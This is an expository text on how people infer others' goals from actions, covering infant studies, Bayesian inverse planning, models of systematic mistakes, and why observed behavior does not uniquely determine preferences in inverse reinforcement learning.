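A dancer who slides left, slides right and jumps ends up where they started. If the dancer were trying to reach an object or place, these movements would be wasted effort. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, asked when observers decide that the movements themselves are the goal.

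In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character named Tim jump and slide from side to side. Twenty-six of them saw him do this among colored balls and boxes, so that he appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said that was his goal. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. About half said he intended to make the movements, and another third suggested a goal outside the movements, such as reaching for something high up. Only two said he had no intention.

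These answers also affected what people expected Tim to do next. Of those who thought the movements were the goal, 84% gave answers that fit a continuing left-right pattern, compared with 58% of those who had watched the same empty scene but thought he was after something else. In a second experiment, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this thought that moving was his goal, so the movements have to look deliberate for people to see them as the goal.

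Schachner and Carey explain why people should treat this as a last resort. Suppose an observer knows that a computer picks numbers at random either from the 50 even numbers up to 100 or from the six powers of two between 2 and 64. The computer prints 16 and then 64. Both rules fit, but the chance of this pair is 1 in 2,500 for even numbers and 1 in 36 for powers of two, so the output is about 69 times more likely under the narrower rule.

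"Tim wants to move like that" resembles the rule about even numbers because some version of it would fit anything he did. "Tim is sorting balls" fits only a few movements, so it gains much more support when he makes one of them. An observer could also describe his exact dance as the goal, which would fit perfectly, but there are so many possible dances that each is very unlikely in advance.

Infants may be able to think this way too. Schwier and colleagues describe a study by Carpenter, Call and Tomasello in which 12-month-olds copied an adult's action when it was an end in itself, but not when it was a means to something else. Meltzoff's experiment contains a similar hint. When the adult handled the objects in arbitrary ways, nine out of ten children copied at least one of these movements, although none achieved anything.

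The most famous experiments on infants can't show whether infants see a movement as a goal in itself. Schachner and Carey point out that Woodward, Gergely and colleagues, and Meltzoff all designed their studies so that an infant who expects or repeats the same movement seems not to have understood the goal. An infant who thought the circle liked jumping would therefore respond just like one who saw no goal in the jumping.

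### Movements meant for a partner

Two people carrying a sofa toward a pair of doors have to agree on which door to use. If the one in front swings wide to the left, the path is longer than it needs to be, but the one at the back knows which door they are heading for. An observer who saw only the front carrier would think the movement was clumsy.

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews evidence that adults acting together slow down, speed up or exaggerate their movements to make themselves easier to predict, and that they often choose a route that takes them more effort if it saves effort for the pair. By 12 months, infants expect an agent acting alone to be efficient, but some studies suggest that they drop this expectation when two agents coordinate to reach a shared goal.

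This doesn't show that infants understand signals. They may find it harder to keep track of two agents and have no clear expectation about either. At 14 months, though, they expect partners to take the shortest route for the pair together, so the presence of a second agent doesn't always stop them from expecting efficient action.

Rizvanović and colleagues also tested how 101 children aged three to six interpret an unnecessary step in a joint task. One or two adults opened a puzzle box using several necessary actions and one unnecessary action, which sometimes required them to coordinate. Children copied the unnecessary action about equally often in every condition, although the researchers had expected them to copy it most often when two adults coordinated to perform it. There was therefore no sign that children saw the action as part of the teamwork.

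Children may copy pointless actions because they want to fit in. In one study that Rizvanović and colleagues describe, four- and five-year-olds saw one person open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children used the inefficient method more when the person who had demonstrated it was in the room. Children also copy unnecessary steps more often when an adult presents them as the way things are done. A person who follows a custom may therefore be acting efficiently if their goal is to do things properly or to please someone.

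### When nothing explains the action

Sometimes the observer can't find an explanation. Baillargeon and colleagues, like Gergely, think this is why the control group in the original jumping film formed no expectation about the circle and looked equally long at both test events. Powell and colleagues' looking times would fit a similar account, in which ignorance is the reason for making no prediction.

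After seeing an agent act inefficiently, infants may soon expect it to act efficiently again. In Liu and Spelke's third experiment, infants who had seen a ball jump for no reason still expected it to jump efficiently once it met a barrier.

These findings would be compatible if infants withhold predictions about an agent in one situation but make them again in a new one. Alternatively, infants may need the barrier because it gives the agent a reason to jump, which makes its behavior intelligible again. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show infants an agent that takes pointless detours, then move its target to a new place with nothing in the way. If infants look longer at another detour than at a straight path, any new situation is enough to restore the expectation of efficient action. If they look equally long at both, but infants who see a new agent in the same scene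 look longer at the detour, then the first group has stopped making predictions about the original agent until an obstacle appears.

Infants may also look equally long at both events on average because their predictions cancel out. After watching the same film, half of Schachner and Carey's adults thought that Tim liked moving and a third thought he was after something else. If infants disagree in the same way, some will find the straight path surprising and others the jump, and the average difference will be close to zero even though every infant expected something. Researchers could check for this by testing each infant several times, because only infants with a prediction should consistently look longer at one kind of event.

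If the effect is as small as the average that Kunin and colleagues found, any such study would need about 130 infants in each group to compare two groups reliably. The studies that produced the current disagreement had around 20.

### Choosing the wrong explanation

Each of these explanations can keep an observer from misreading an action that doesn't match the actor's goal, but it can also lead the observer to ignore evidence that they inferred the wrong goal.

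| Explanation | Misreading it prevents | Misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | He wanted to break the cup | He smashed the cup on purpose, but the observer decides that he slipped |
| The agent was unable | She dropped the toy because she didn't want to share it | She refused to share, but the observer puts it down to clumsiness |
| There was a constraint | She likes switching on lights with her forehead | She had other options and chose this one, but the observer thinks she had to |
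| The agent was ignorant or mistaken | She wants the empty box | She knows what is in the box and wants it anyway, but the observer "corrects" her choice |
| It is the agent's usual style | Every extra step has a purpose | The walk past the bakery is just a habit |
| The movement is the goal | A dancer is looking for something | Someone who avoids an obstacle that the observer can't see must enjoy detours |
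| It is a signal to a partner | The person carrying the sofa is clumsy | A clumsy person is trying to tell someone something |

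## Goal inference as Bayesian inverse planning

An observer who can think of several explanations for an action has to judge how strongly the action supports each. Since the mid-2000s, cognitive scientists have used probability theory to describe how people might do this. In *inverse planning*, an observer infers goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have led a planner to the observed actions.

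*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes goal inference as running the principle of rationality in reverse. A planner turns a goal into actions, and an observer works backward from the actions to the goal.

The observer starts with a *prior* $P(g)$, the probability of each goal $g$ before the agent does anything. A planner supplies $P(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of each goal once the observer has seen the action:

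$$P(g \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\,P(g')}.$$

The sum runs over every goal the observer considers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable if agents who have it are more likely to act this way than agents who don't.

### One step in a corridor

An observer who took the efficiency assumption literally would use a planner that always picks the cheapest action. A single wasted step would then rule out a goal for good, even if everything else the agent did pointed to it. Most models therefore use *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

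$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value, for an agent with goal $g$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the agent approaches perfect efficiency.

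Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, five steps from goal A at the left end and five steps from goal B at the right end. It can step left or right, and each step costs 1. A step left leaves it 4 steps from A and 6 from B, while a step right leaves it 6 from A and 4 from B. The cost of the step itself is the same either way and cancels out. An agent that wants A therefore steps left with probability

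$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-4\beta}}{e^{-4\beta} + e^{-6\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, an agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.88, and an agent that wants B steps left with probability 0.12. If the observer starts with even odds, seeing a single step left raises the probability that the agent wants A to 0.88. At $\beta = 0.25$, the same step raises it only to 0.62.

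The two observers disagree only about how competent the agent is. Both know the corridor, start with the same odds and see the same step. In this corridor, each step left multiplies the odds in favor of A by $e^{2\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.6 at $\beta = 0.25$. The observer who uses the lower value needs four such steps to become as confident as the other is after one.

Choosing a value of $\beta$ thus means choosing a rationality prior that puts all its weight on a single planner. An observer could also spread the weight by treating the two values of $\beta$ as equally likely. This observer gives A a probability of 0.75 after one step, and can learn about the agent's competence at the same time as its goal. For example, the sequence left, right, left, right is about five times as likely at $\beta = 0.25$ as at $\beta = 1$, whichever goal the agent has. The adults in Ongchoco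 and Jara-Ettinger's study, who learned to discount an agent's quirks, may have been doing something similar.

$\beta$ can be negative. At $\beta = -1$, the agent tends to pick the worse action, and the probability of A after a step left is 0.12. This agent corresponds to the figure that was trying to avoid the ball.

The same parts also produce predictions, which is what an experiment on looking times needs. The observer averages over the goals the agent might have:

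$$P(a' \mid a) = \sum_g P(a' \mid g)\,P(g \mid a).$$

After one step left, the probability that the next step is also to the left is 0.79 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.53 at $\beta = 0.25$. A turn to the right would therefore surprise an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ but hardly surprise one who assumes $\beta = 0.25$. If infants reason at all like this, how long they look at an inefficient action depends on how efficient they expected the agent to be. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used an early version of the model to predict what an agent will do when the obstacles around it change, as in the films with the missing wall.

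### Goals that change and stops on the way

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with an example that has at least three explanations: a woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Each explanation corresponds to a different prior over goals, and the researchers built a model for each.

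In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it reaches it. In the changing-goal model, it may switch goals after any step, with probability $\gamma$. In the subgoal model, it may have to pass through another place on the way to its goal. The researchers also tested a simple rule with no memory, under which an agent probably wants whatever it last moved toward. This rule is the changing-goal model with $\gamma = 1$, because if an agent picks a new goal after every step, its earlier steps are no evidence of its current goal.

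In the corridor, these assumptions can lead to very different inferences. Suppose the agent takes three steps left and then one step right, and $\beta$ is 1. An observer who assumes a fixed goal gives A a probability of 0.98, because the three steps toward A outweigh the one toward B. An observer who thinks the agent has a one in four chance of choosing again between A and B after each step gives A 0.45. An observer who considers only the last step gives A 0.12.

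Adults in the experiments watched animated "aliens" move through small mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each of three marked goals was at various points along the alien's path. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

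| Assumption about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Wants whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

People apparently used different prior assumptions in different tasks. In each experiment, the prior that best fit people's judgments was also the one that best explained the aliens' movements, so an ideal observer choosing among the four priors would have picked the same one. This weakens the concern that researchers can always find some prior that fits.

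Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought the alien was less likely to want goal B, because the gap offered a shorter way there. When the wall was solid, they drew no such conclusion from the same path. The 12-month-olds in Gergely and colleagues' experiment seemed to make the same inference about a jump over an obstacle, though only the adults could express theirs in numbers.

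People also needed more evidence to infer a subgoal when they could explain the detour without one. A small deviation might be an accident, and an obstacle might make a larger one necessary. People became confident when an alien started from several different places and each time went far out of its way to pass through the same spot. The model explains this without a special rule. Each wasted step is improbable for an agent heading straight for its goal, and these small probabilities multiply, so after enough wasted steps it is more plausible that the agent wanted to visit that spot.

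In the first experiment, the best-fitting value of $\beta$ was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the changing-goal model, although both were fitted to the same judgments of the same aliens. The fixed-goal model can explain a change of direction only as an accident, so it fits best when the aliens are assumed to make more mistakes. A low estimate of $\beta$ may therefore mean that an agent is careless or that the model leaves out the reason for what the agent did.

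### Wanting a truck that isn't there

These models assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to agents who have to look for what they want.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

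Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though that truck never appears in the scene. An observer who looks only for the object at the end of an efficient path would conclude that he likes Korean food best and took an inefficient route to it.

The researchers replaced the Markov decision process with a *partially observable* one, in which the agent sees only part of the world and has to plan with probabilities about the rest. The observer now assumes three things about the student. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, he updates his beliefs sensibly when he sees it, and he acts efficiently given what he believes. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes

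$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\,P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(b_0, d, s),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $o$ is what the agent sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are its beliefs before and after seeing it, and $d$ is what it wants. The planner is still Boltzmann-rational, and each step still has a small cost.

Sixteen adults rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 versions of the story. In a second experiment, 176 adults saw only the path of someone looking for his favorite food cart and had to infer where each cart was. The researchers compared the full model with one in which the agent already knows where everything is, one in which walking costs nothing, and a set of rules that map movements directly to judgments. The figures are correlations between each model's judgments and people's average answers.

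| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules about movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out beliefs also made the predictions about desires worse, and leaving out effort ruined the predictions about beliefs. This makes sense because inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other. If the student didn't mind walking farther for nothing, his detour wouldn't be evidence that he hoped to find a Mexican truck.

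The correlation for desires comes mostly from differences between types of story. The 73 stories fall into seven types, such as "goes around the building and comes back." After the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual stories no longer tracked people's ratings of desire (partial correlation 0.07). The model distinguished the seven types, but people seem to have ignored the finer differences in distance that it also uses. For beliefs, the predictions for individual stories still tracked people's ratings to some extent after the same control (0.28).

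The researchers originally generated 78 stories but left out five because the agent's behavior in them made no sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable in a test of how people interpret sensible behavior, but it means the first experiment provides no evidence about how they interpret irrational behavior.

### From movements to choices

Many preferences show in what people pick rather than where they walk. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, applied the same idea to choices between bags of candy. They assumed that the value of a bag is the sum of the values of the candies in it, and that people choose a bag $j$ with probability

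$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(U_k)}.$$

Economists call this the logit model. It is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ absorbed into the units of value.

In the first experiment, students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked candy X. The top-ranked choice was to take a single X and give up a bag of four other candies. A choice near the bottom was to take X together with three other candies and give up just one, which reveals very little because almost anyone would do the same. The model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although the researchers hadn't fitted the model to the students' answers.

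Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to a person, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. The expected value of X is then 1.40. It rises to 1.51 if she picks X over one other candy, and to 1.56 if she picks it over two others. Yet someone who values X at 2 is less likely to pick it from three candies than from two, because an imperfect chooser has more chances to pick something else. An observer who considered only this likelihood would wrongly treat the choice from two candies as stronger evidence that she likes X. Bayes' rule requires the observer to also consider how likely the choice is from anyone, whatever their preferences. A model that used only the likelihood had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' rankings.

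Other students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The inverse model did less well here (0.90), and the students agreed less with one another. The researchers also tried to predict the rankings from up to ten features of each choice, such as how many items the person gave up. All ten features together predicted the candy rankings less well than the inverse model did, but two features were enough to beat it on the shock rankings.

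A second experiment used a case that an earlier theory couldn't resolve. Under that theory, choosing X is stronger evidence of a preference for X when the person gets fewer other things with it and when she gives up more. Suppose Rachel takes X alone and turns down two bags with one candy each, while Lee takes X and another candy and turns down two bags with two candies each. Rachel's choice is stronger evidence by the first principle, but Lee's is stronger by the second. The inverse model rates Rachel's as slightly stronger, and so did the people in the experiment. In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others always to choose the most valuable option, which supports using a model that allows for some error.

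### Mistakes that aren't random

Boltzmann rationality assumes that each mistake is independent of the others and that serious mistakes are rare, so errors average out over a long series of actions, but people's actual mistakes often don't. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman listed three departures from near-optimal choice that machines have to deal with when they learn what people value: false beliefs, poor planning, and choices that are inconsistent over time, as when someone sets an early alarm at night and turns it off in the morning.

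An agent that wants A but has mixed up the two ends of the corridor walks five steps right and arrives at B. At $\beta = 1$, five wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 42,000 if they are independent errors. The odds in favor of B are about 22,000 to 1, so the observer is almost certain of the wrong goal.

Now suppose the observer knows that one agent in twenty mixes up the ends. A single error explains all five steps, so the probability that the agent wants A is still 5%. More steps toward B wouldn't lower it, because an agent that wants A but thinks it is at B's end walks the same way as one that wants B. The observer needs different evidence, such as what the agent does when it arrives.

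Some mistakes come from planning too little. Suppose someone wants a gem behind two locked doors, picks up the nearest key, opens the first door and only then realizes they have no key left for the second. A perfect planner who wanted that gem would have fetched another key first. An observer who expects near-perfect planning will take the opened door as evidence that the person wanted something else.

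Zhi-Xuan and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a model of agents that plan only part of the way ahead. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches some limit, carries out what it has found so far, and then searches again. The observer doesn't know the limit or the plan, and infers them along with the goal. Written out, the agent's unfinished plan $p_t$ becomes another hidden quantity between its goal and its actions:

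$$P(g, p_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(p_t \mid p_{t-1}, s_t, g)\,P(a_t \mid p_t, s_t).$$

We would now expect someone who wants the gem but hasn't thought about the second door to open the first. An agent that plans like this can spend a long time on a mistake, and it repeats the mistake whenever the same search stops too soon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that their method inferred goals better than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including from attempts that failed or involved backtracking. An observer who recognizes a goal before the attempt fails can also help the agent.

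Alanqary and colleagues (2021) added two more sources of error, for a total of three: an agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, follow a bad plan because it stopped searching too early, or make a slip while carrying out a good plan. Someone spelling a word with blocks could misremember the word, bury a block they will need later, or drop one. They asked people to infer goals in a block-stacking task and in a maze with gems behind locked doors. A model that allowed for all these mistakes matched people's answers better than models that didn't.

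Meltzoff's 18-month-olds seemed to allow for a slip of the hand, but it isn't clear that they knew anything about plans that stop too soon. Adults probably learn from experience many of the ways people go wrong.

Each new kind of mistake the observer allows for also makes the inferred goal less certain. In the corridor, allowing for one confused agent in twenty reduced the odds in favor of B from 22,000:1 to 19:1. The lower odds are better if people mix up the ends that often, but if they hardly ever do, the observer is giving good evidence too little weight.

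### Deciding whom to watch

More recent studies examine when it is worth watching someone. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players in a treasure hunt had to reach a chest that was often behind a colored barrier. To pass the barrier, they needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They didn't know which wizard had it, but another character did. At each turn, players could pay a little to watch that character take a step, or pay more to take a step themselves.

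A character that needs the same amulet gives away the answer by walking toward the right wizard. A character that wants a different chest may never go near one. Players therefore had to infer its goal in order to decide whether its next steps would tell them anything. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, write the expected cost of watching as

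$$Q_{\text{watch}} = \sum_i p_i \left( c\,T_i + C_i \right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$ about what the character wants and believes, $c$ is the cost of watching one step, $T_i$ is how many steps the player would have to watch, and $C_i$ is what the player's own search would cost afterward. The probabilities come from the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule. The player should watch if the total is less than the cost of searching alone.

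For example, suppose that searching alone would take 12 steps. If the character needs the same amulet, watching for three steps will reveal the wizard and leave a 6-step search, for a total of 9. If it doesn't, the player will still have to search for 12 steps after watching, for a total of 15. When the probability of a shared need is 0.8, watching first takes an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 15 = 10.2 steps, so it is better than searching immediately. When the probability is 0.4, the average is 12.6 steps, and the player should start searching.

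People behaved much like this. In the 2025 study, players watched for about three steps on one map and seven when the researchers added two more wizards to it. Across maps, the model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. In the 2026 study's four experiments, some of which had two characters to choose from, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95. Models that inferred goals but ignored the tradeoff between watching longer and searching more watched longer than people did, and models that didn't infer goals fit people's behavior poorly.

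In the earlier study, people watched slightly longer than the model did, often by a step or two. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were allowing for the possibility that the character's last step was a mistake. In terms of the corridor example, they may have been using a lower $\beta$. If that is right, how long people watch before they act could indirectly measure how rational they think someone is.

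### Whether people compute this

A model can predict people's judgments without working the way people do. Baker and colleagues say their model describes what people infer, not the steps they take to infer it. In the food-truck task, for instance, someone could reach similar answers with much less work by first guessing what the student wants, without assuming anything about his beliefs, and then using that guess to work out what he must have believed.

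Several results strengthen the objection. In the first maze experiment, the rule that agents want whatever they last moved toward correlated at 0.96 with people's judgments, compared with 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. In the food-truck task, rules about movement also did as well as the full model on judgments about beliefs. In the candy experiment, two other formulas for how people choose fit almost exactly as well as the logit, so the data can't show which formula, if any, people have in mind.

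Averages can also mislead, because if people use different shortcuts, the mean of their answers may look more sophisticated than any one person's. In the experiment with electric shocks, 21 of the 39 participants gave rankings that a single feature predicted better than the inverse model did, and that feature varied between participants.

The best argument against explaining these judgments with simple movement rules is that the rules don't carry over to new tasks. They needed 10 fitted parameters to predict judgments in the first food-truck experiment and 48 new ones in the second, where they still did much worse than the full model. The full model needed only a value of $\beta$ for each experiment. The differences between the models also come from cases that the researchers designed to distinguish them. When an alien had gone around a wall with a gap in it, its next few steps were often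 equally good for goals A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely, so they must have remembered the earlier part of the path, which the simple rule cannot use.

It is unclear whether people infer goals using a theory of how rational agents behave, or by imagining that they have the goal themselves and considering what they would do. Baker and colleagues point out that their equations fit both accounts, because the planner in the formula could represent either a theory of other people or the observer's own ability to plan. They suggest measuring how observers act in a maze and testing whether this predicts how they interpret someone else's path through it.

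All of the judgments in these experiments came from adults, and infants' looking times are too noisy to test predictions this fine.

A good fit also doesn't show whether the observers are right. The aliens and the student were animations whose goals the researchers made up. Baker and colleagues think that people may plan quite well when they walk toward food, and that observers are accurate to expect this of them. But they add that people may expect the same rationality in situations where hardly anyone is rational.

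### When there are many possible goals

The participants in most of these experiments knew the possible goals in advance, because the researchers had marked them with letters. Outside the laboratory, there can be many more possible goals. The subgoal model allowed any square of a 17-by-8 grid to be the goal and any square to be the stop on the way, giving up to 18,496 combinations. A second stop would raise this to about 2.5 million. For each combination, the observer has to work out how an agent would plan.

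Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan in a partially observable world, where the agent doesn't know everything, is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. Their own tasks were small enough for these methods, and the food-cart experiment had only 24 possible worlds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm saves computation by considering only a sample of possible guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted the agent's actions. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never plans all the way to every goal. Ying and colleagues used a version of this algorithm in the treasure hunt, but they calculated the probabilities for every path in advance and looked them up during the game.

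Another way is to replace the planner with a language model. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use one to estimate how likely each action is for someone with a given goal and belief. To compare two explanations of why a person opened the fridge, their system scores how much better one explanation predicts each action so far than the other does, then adds up the scores. This is the same calculation as in the corridor, except that nobody has to specify how much effort each action takes.

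The system correctly answered 81.3% of 600 questions about videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, compared with 93.0% for people. Larger language models did better than smaller ones, but training on examples from the simulator helped more than size alone. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show what current ones can do.

A system like this still has a rationality prior, which is whatever the language model has learned about how people act, including some of their typical mistakes. This may be more accurate than treating mistakes as random noise, but it is much harder to inspect or adjust than a single number such as $\beta$.

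None of these methods helps if the agent's actual goal isn't among those the observer considers. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those goals, and a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If the agent in the corridor is walking to a light switch two steps to the left, an observer who has considered only A and B will be 98% sure that the goal is A by the time the agent reaches the switch.

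## Why behavior alone does not determine preferences

An observer may get someone's goal wrong because they never considered the right one or saw too little. But preferences can remain unclear even to an observer who considers every possible goal and knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. If the observer knows how the agent plans, several reward functions will still lead to the same behavior, though watching the agent in a new setting can usually narrow them down. Without knowing how the agent plans, the observer can't rule out any reward function, even by watching the agent in a new setting.

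### Several reward functions for one planner

When Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they pointed out that a reward of zero for everything explains any behavior. If every outcome has the same reward, whether zero or another constant, all actions are equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Boltzmann rationality excludes constant rewards, because an agent with a constant reward would act at random, but other reward functions can still explain the same behavior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example: an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

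In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of such alternatives. Take a reward function $r$ and choose any number $h(s)$ for each state. The new reward function

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

leads to the same behavior as the old one. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains $h$ when it enters a state and loses it again when it leaves, so along any route almost everything cancels. With discounting, all that remains in the long run is $-h$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route and so can't change which one is best.

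In the film with the wall, let $h$ be −4 for square 2 and zero everywhere else. The first step, into square 2, is now worth −5 instead of −1, and the leap from there to the ball is worth 11 instead of 7. The total is still 6, so the figure still jumps the wall, but it now dislikes square 2 and enjoys leaping out of it.

Without the wall, the two figures behave differently. The original figure walks to the ball, for a total of 7. For the new figure, walking is worth −5 − 1 + 9 = 3, while a step followed by a leap is still worth 6, so it keeps leaping. The new rewards give back the 4 points when the figure leaps out of square 2 but not when it steps toward the ball, which the wall used to prevent. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions with identical consequences in one environment can predict different behavior in another.

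In the extreme case, an observer can fit an agent's behavior perfectly by assuming that the agent likes doing whatever it usually does. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the observer can set its reward to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward is useless for predicting what the agent would do if its situation changed.

The film has five squares and three actions, so the observer must infer 15 rewards, one for each action in each square. A complete record of how often the figure takes each action supplies only two independent numbers per square, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The observer therefore has 10 numbers, five fewer than needed, with one missing for each value of $h$.

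Economists often fill this gap by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of serialized fiction readers described by Rawat and Rust, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assume that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. They can then infer the value of reading each episode from how often people continue. But if the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, so researchers can't tell from the fit that the rewards are wrong.

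The other remedy is to watch the agent in a second environment. Each environment has its own undetermined $h$, but the same rewards have to fit both. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the two environments respond differently enough to the agent's actions, the rewards are determined except for a constant added to all of them. An observer with limited data needs environments that differ a lot, because small differences can leave large errors in the inferred rewards.

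Favoring simple explanations can also reduce the ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards may change over time, which makes the problem worse because every moment could have its own reward function. They choose the explanation in which the rewards change least often, and prove that their algorithm finds it efficiently. This still assumes that the simplest explanation is right, but the assumption is reasonable if the observer knows how the agent plans.

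Adding a constant to every reward is harmless. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves their ranking, but it can matter when the observer is unsure how reliable the agent is. In the Boltzmann formula, doubling every reward and halving the reliability parameter $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell someone who wants the ball badly and acts carelessly from someone who wants it mildly and acts carefully. The observer can predict either person's choices without knowing which is which, but needs to know to decide who should get the only ball.

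### When the planner could be anything

Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer who, unlike any real one, knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state. Watching more behavior would teach this observer nothing, but the observer must still split the behavior into a reward function and a planner.

Any reward function can fit the observed behavior, and the proof takes one line. Some planner produces that behavior whatever reward function it is given, so that planner can be paired with any reward function.

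Suppose a helper must either give the figure the ball or keep it away, without knowing whether the figure wants it. Either choice could be the worst possible one, and flipping a coin only halves the expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, the loss would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

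Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this strategy, Occam's razor, fails for preferences.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone.

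Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because building them from the behavior takes only a few extra lines of code. The first three rows of the table are such pairs. The last row reverses the intended explanation of the film.

| Planner | Rewards | What this means for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the behavior whatever the rewards are | None | It jumps the wall but doesn't care about anything |
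| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | Each movement is exactly what it wants to do at that moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | It hates every movement it makes |
| Seeks the lowest total | Ball −10, step +1, leap +3 | It is trying to avoid the ball |

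All four pairs match the figure's behavior with the wall up, with the wall gone and in every other scene.

The argument then depends on the intended pair, the one that people would find reasonable, being more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. A reasonable account of a person has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, people who had thought about the last digits of their social security numbers offered more for goods when those digits were high, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details, but the first three pairs don't need them because they don't separate what the person wants from what the person does by mistake.

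They add that people differ on which explanation of a behavior is reasonable. In a study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If behavior doesn't settle such questions, a program has to include the answers as extra information, which makes it longer.

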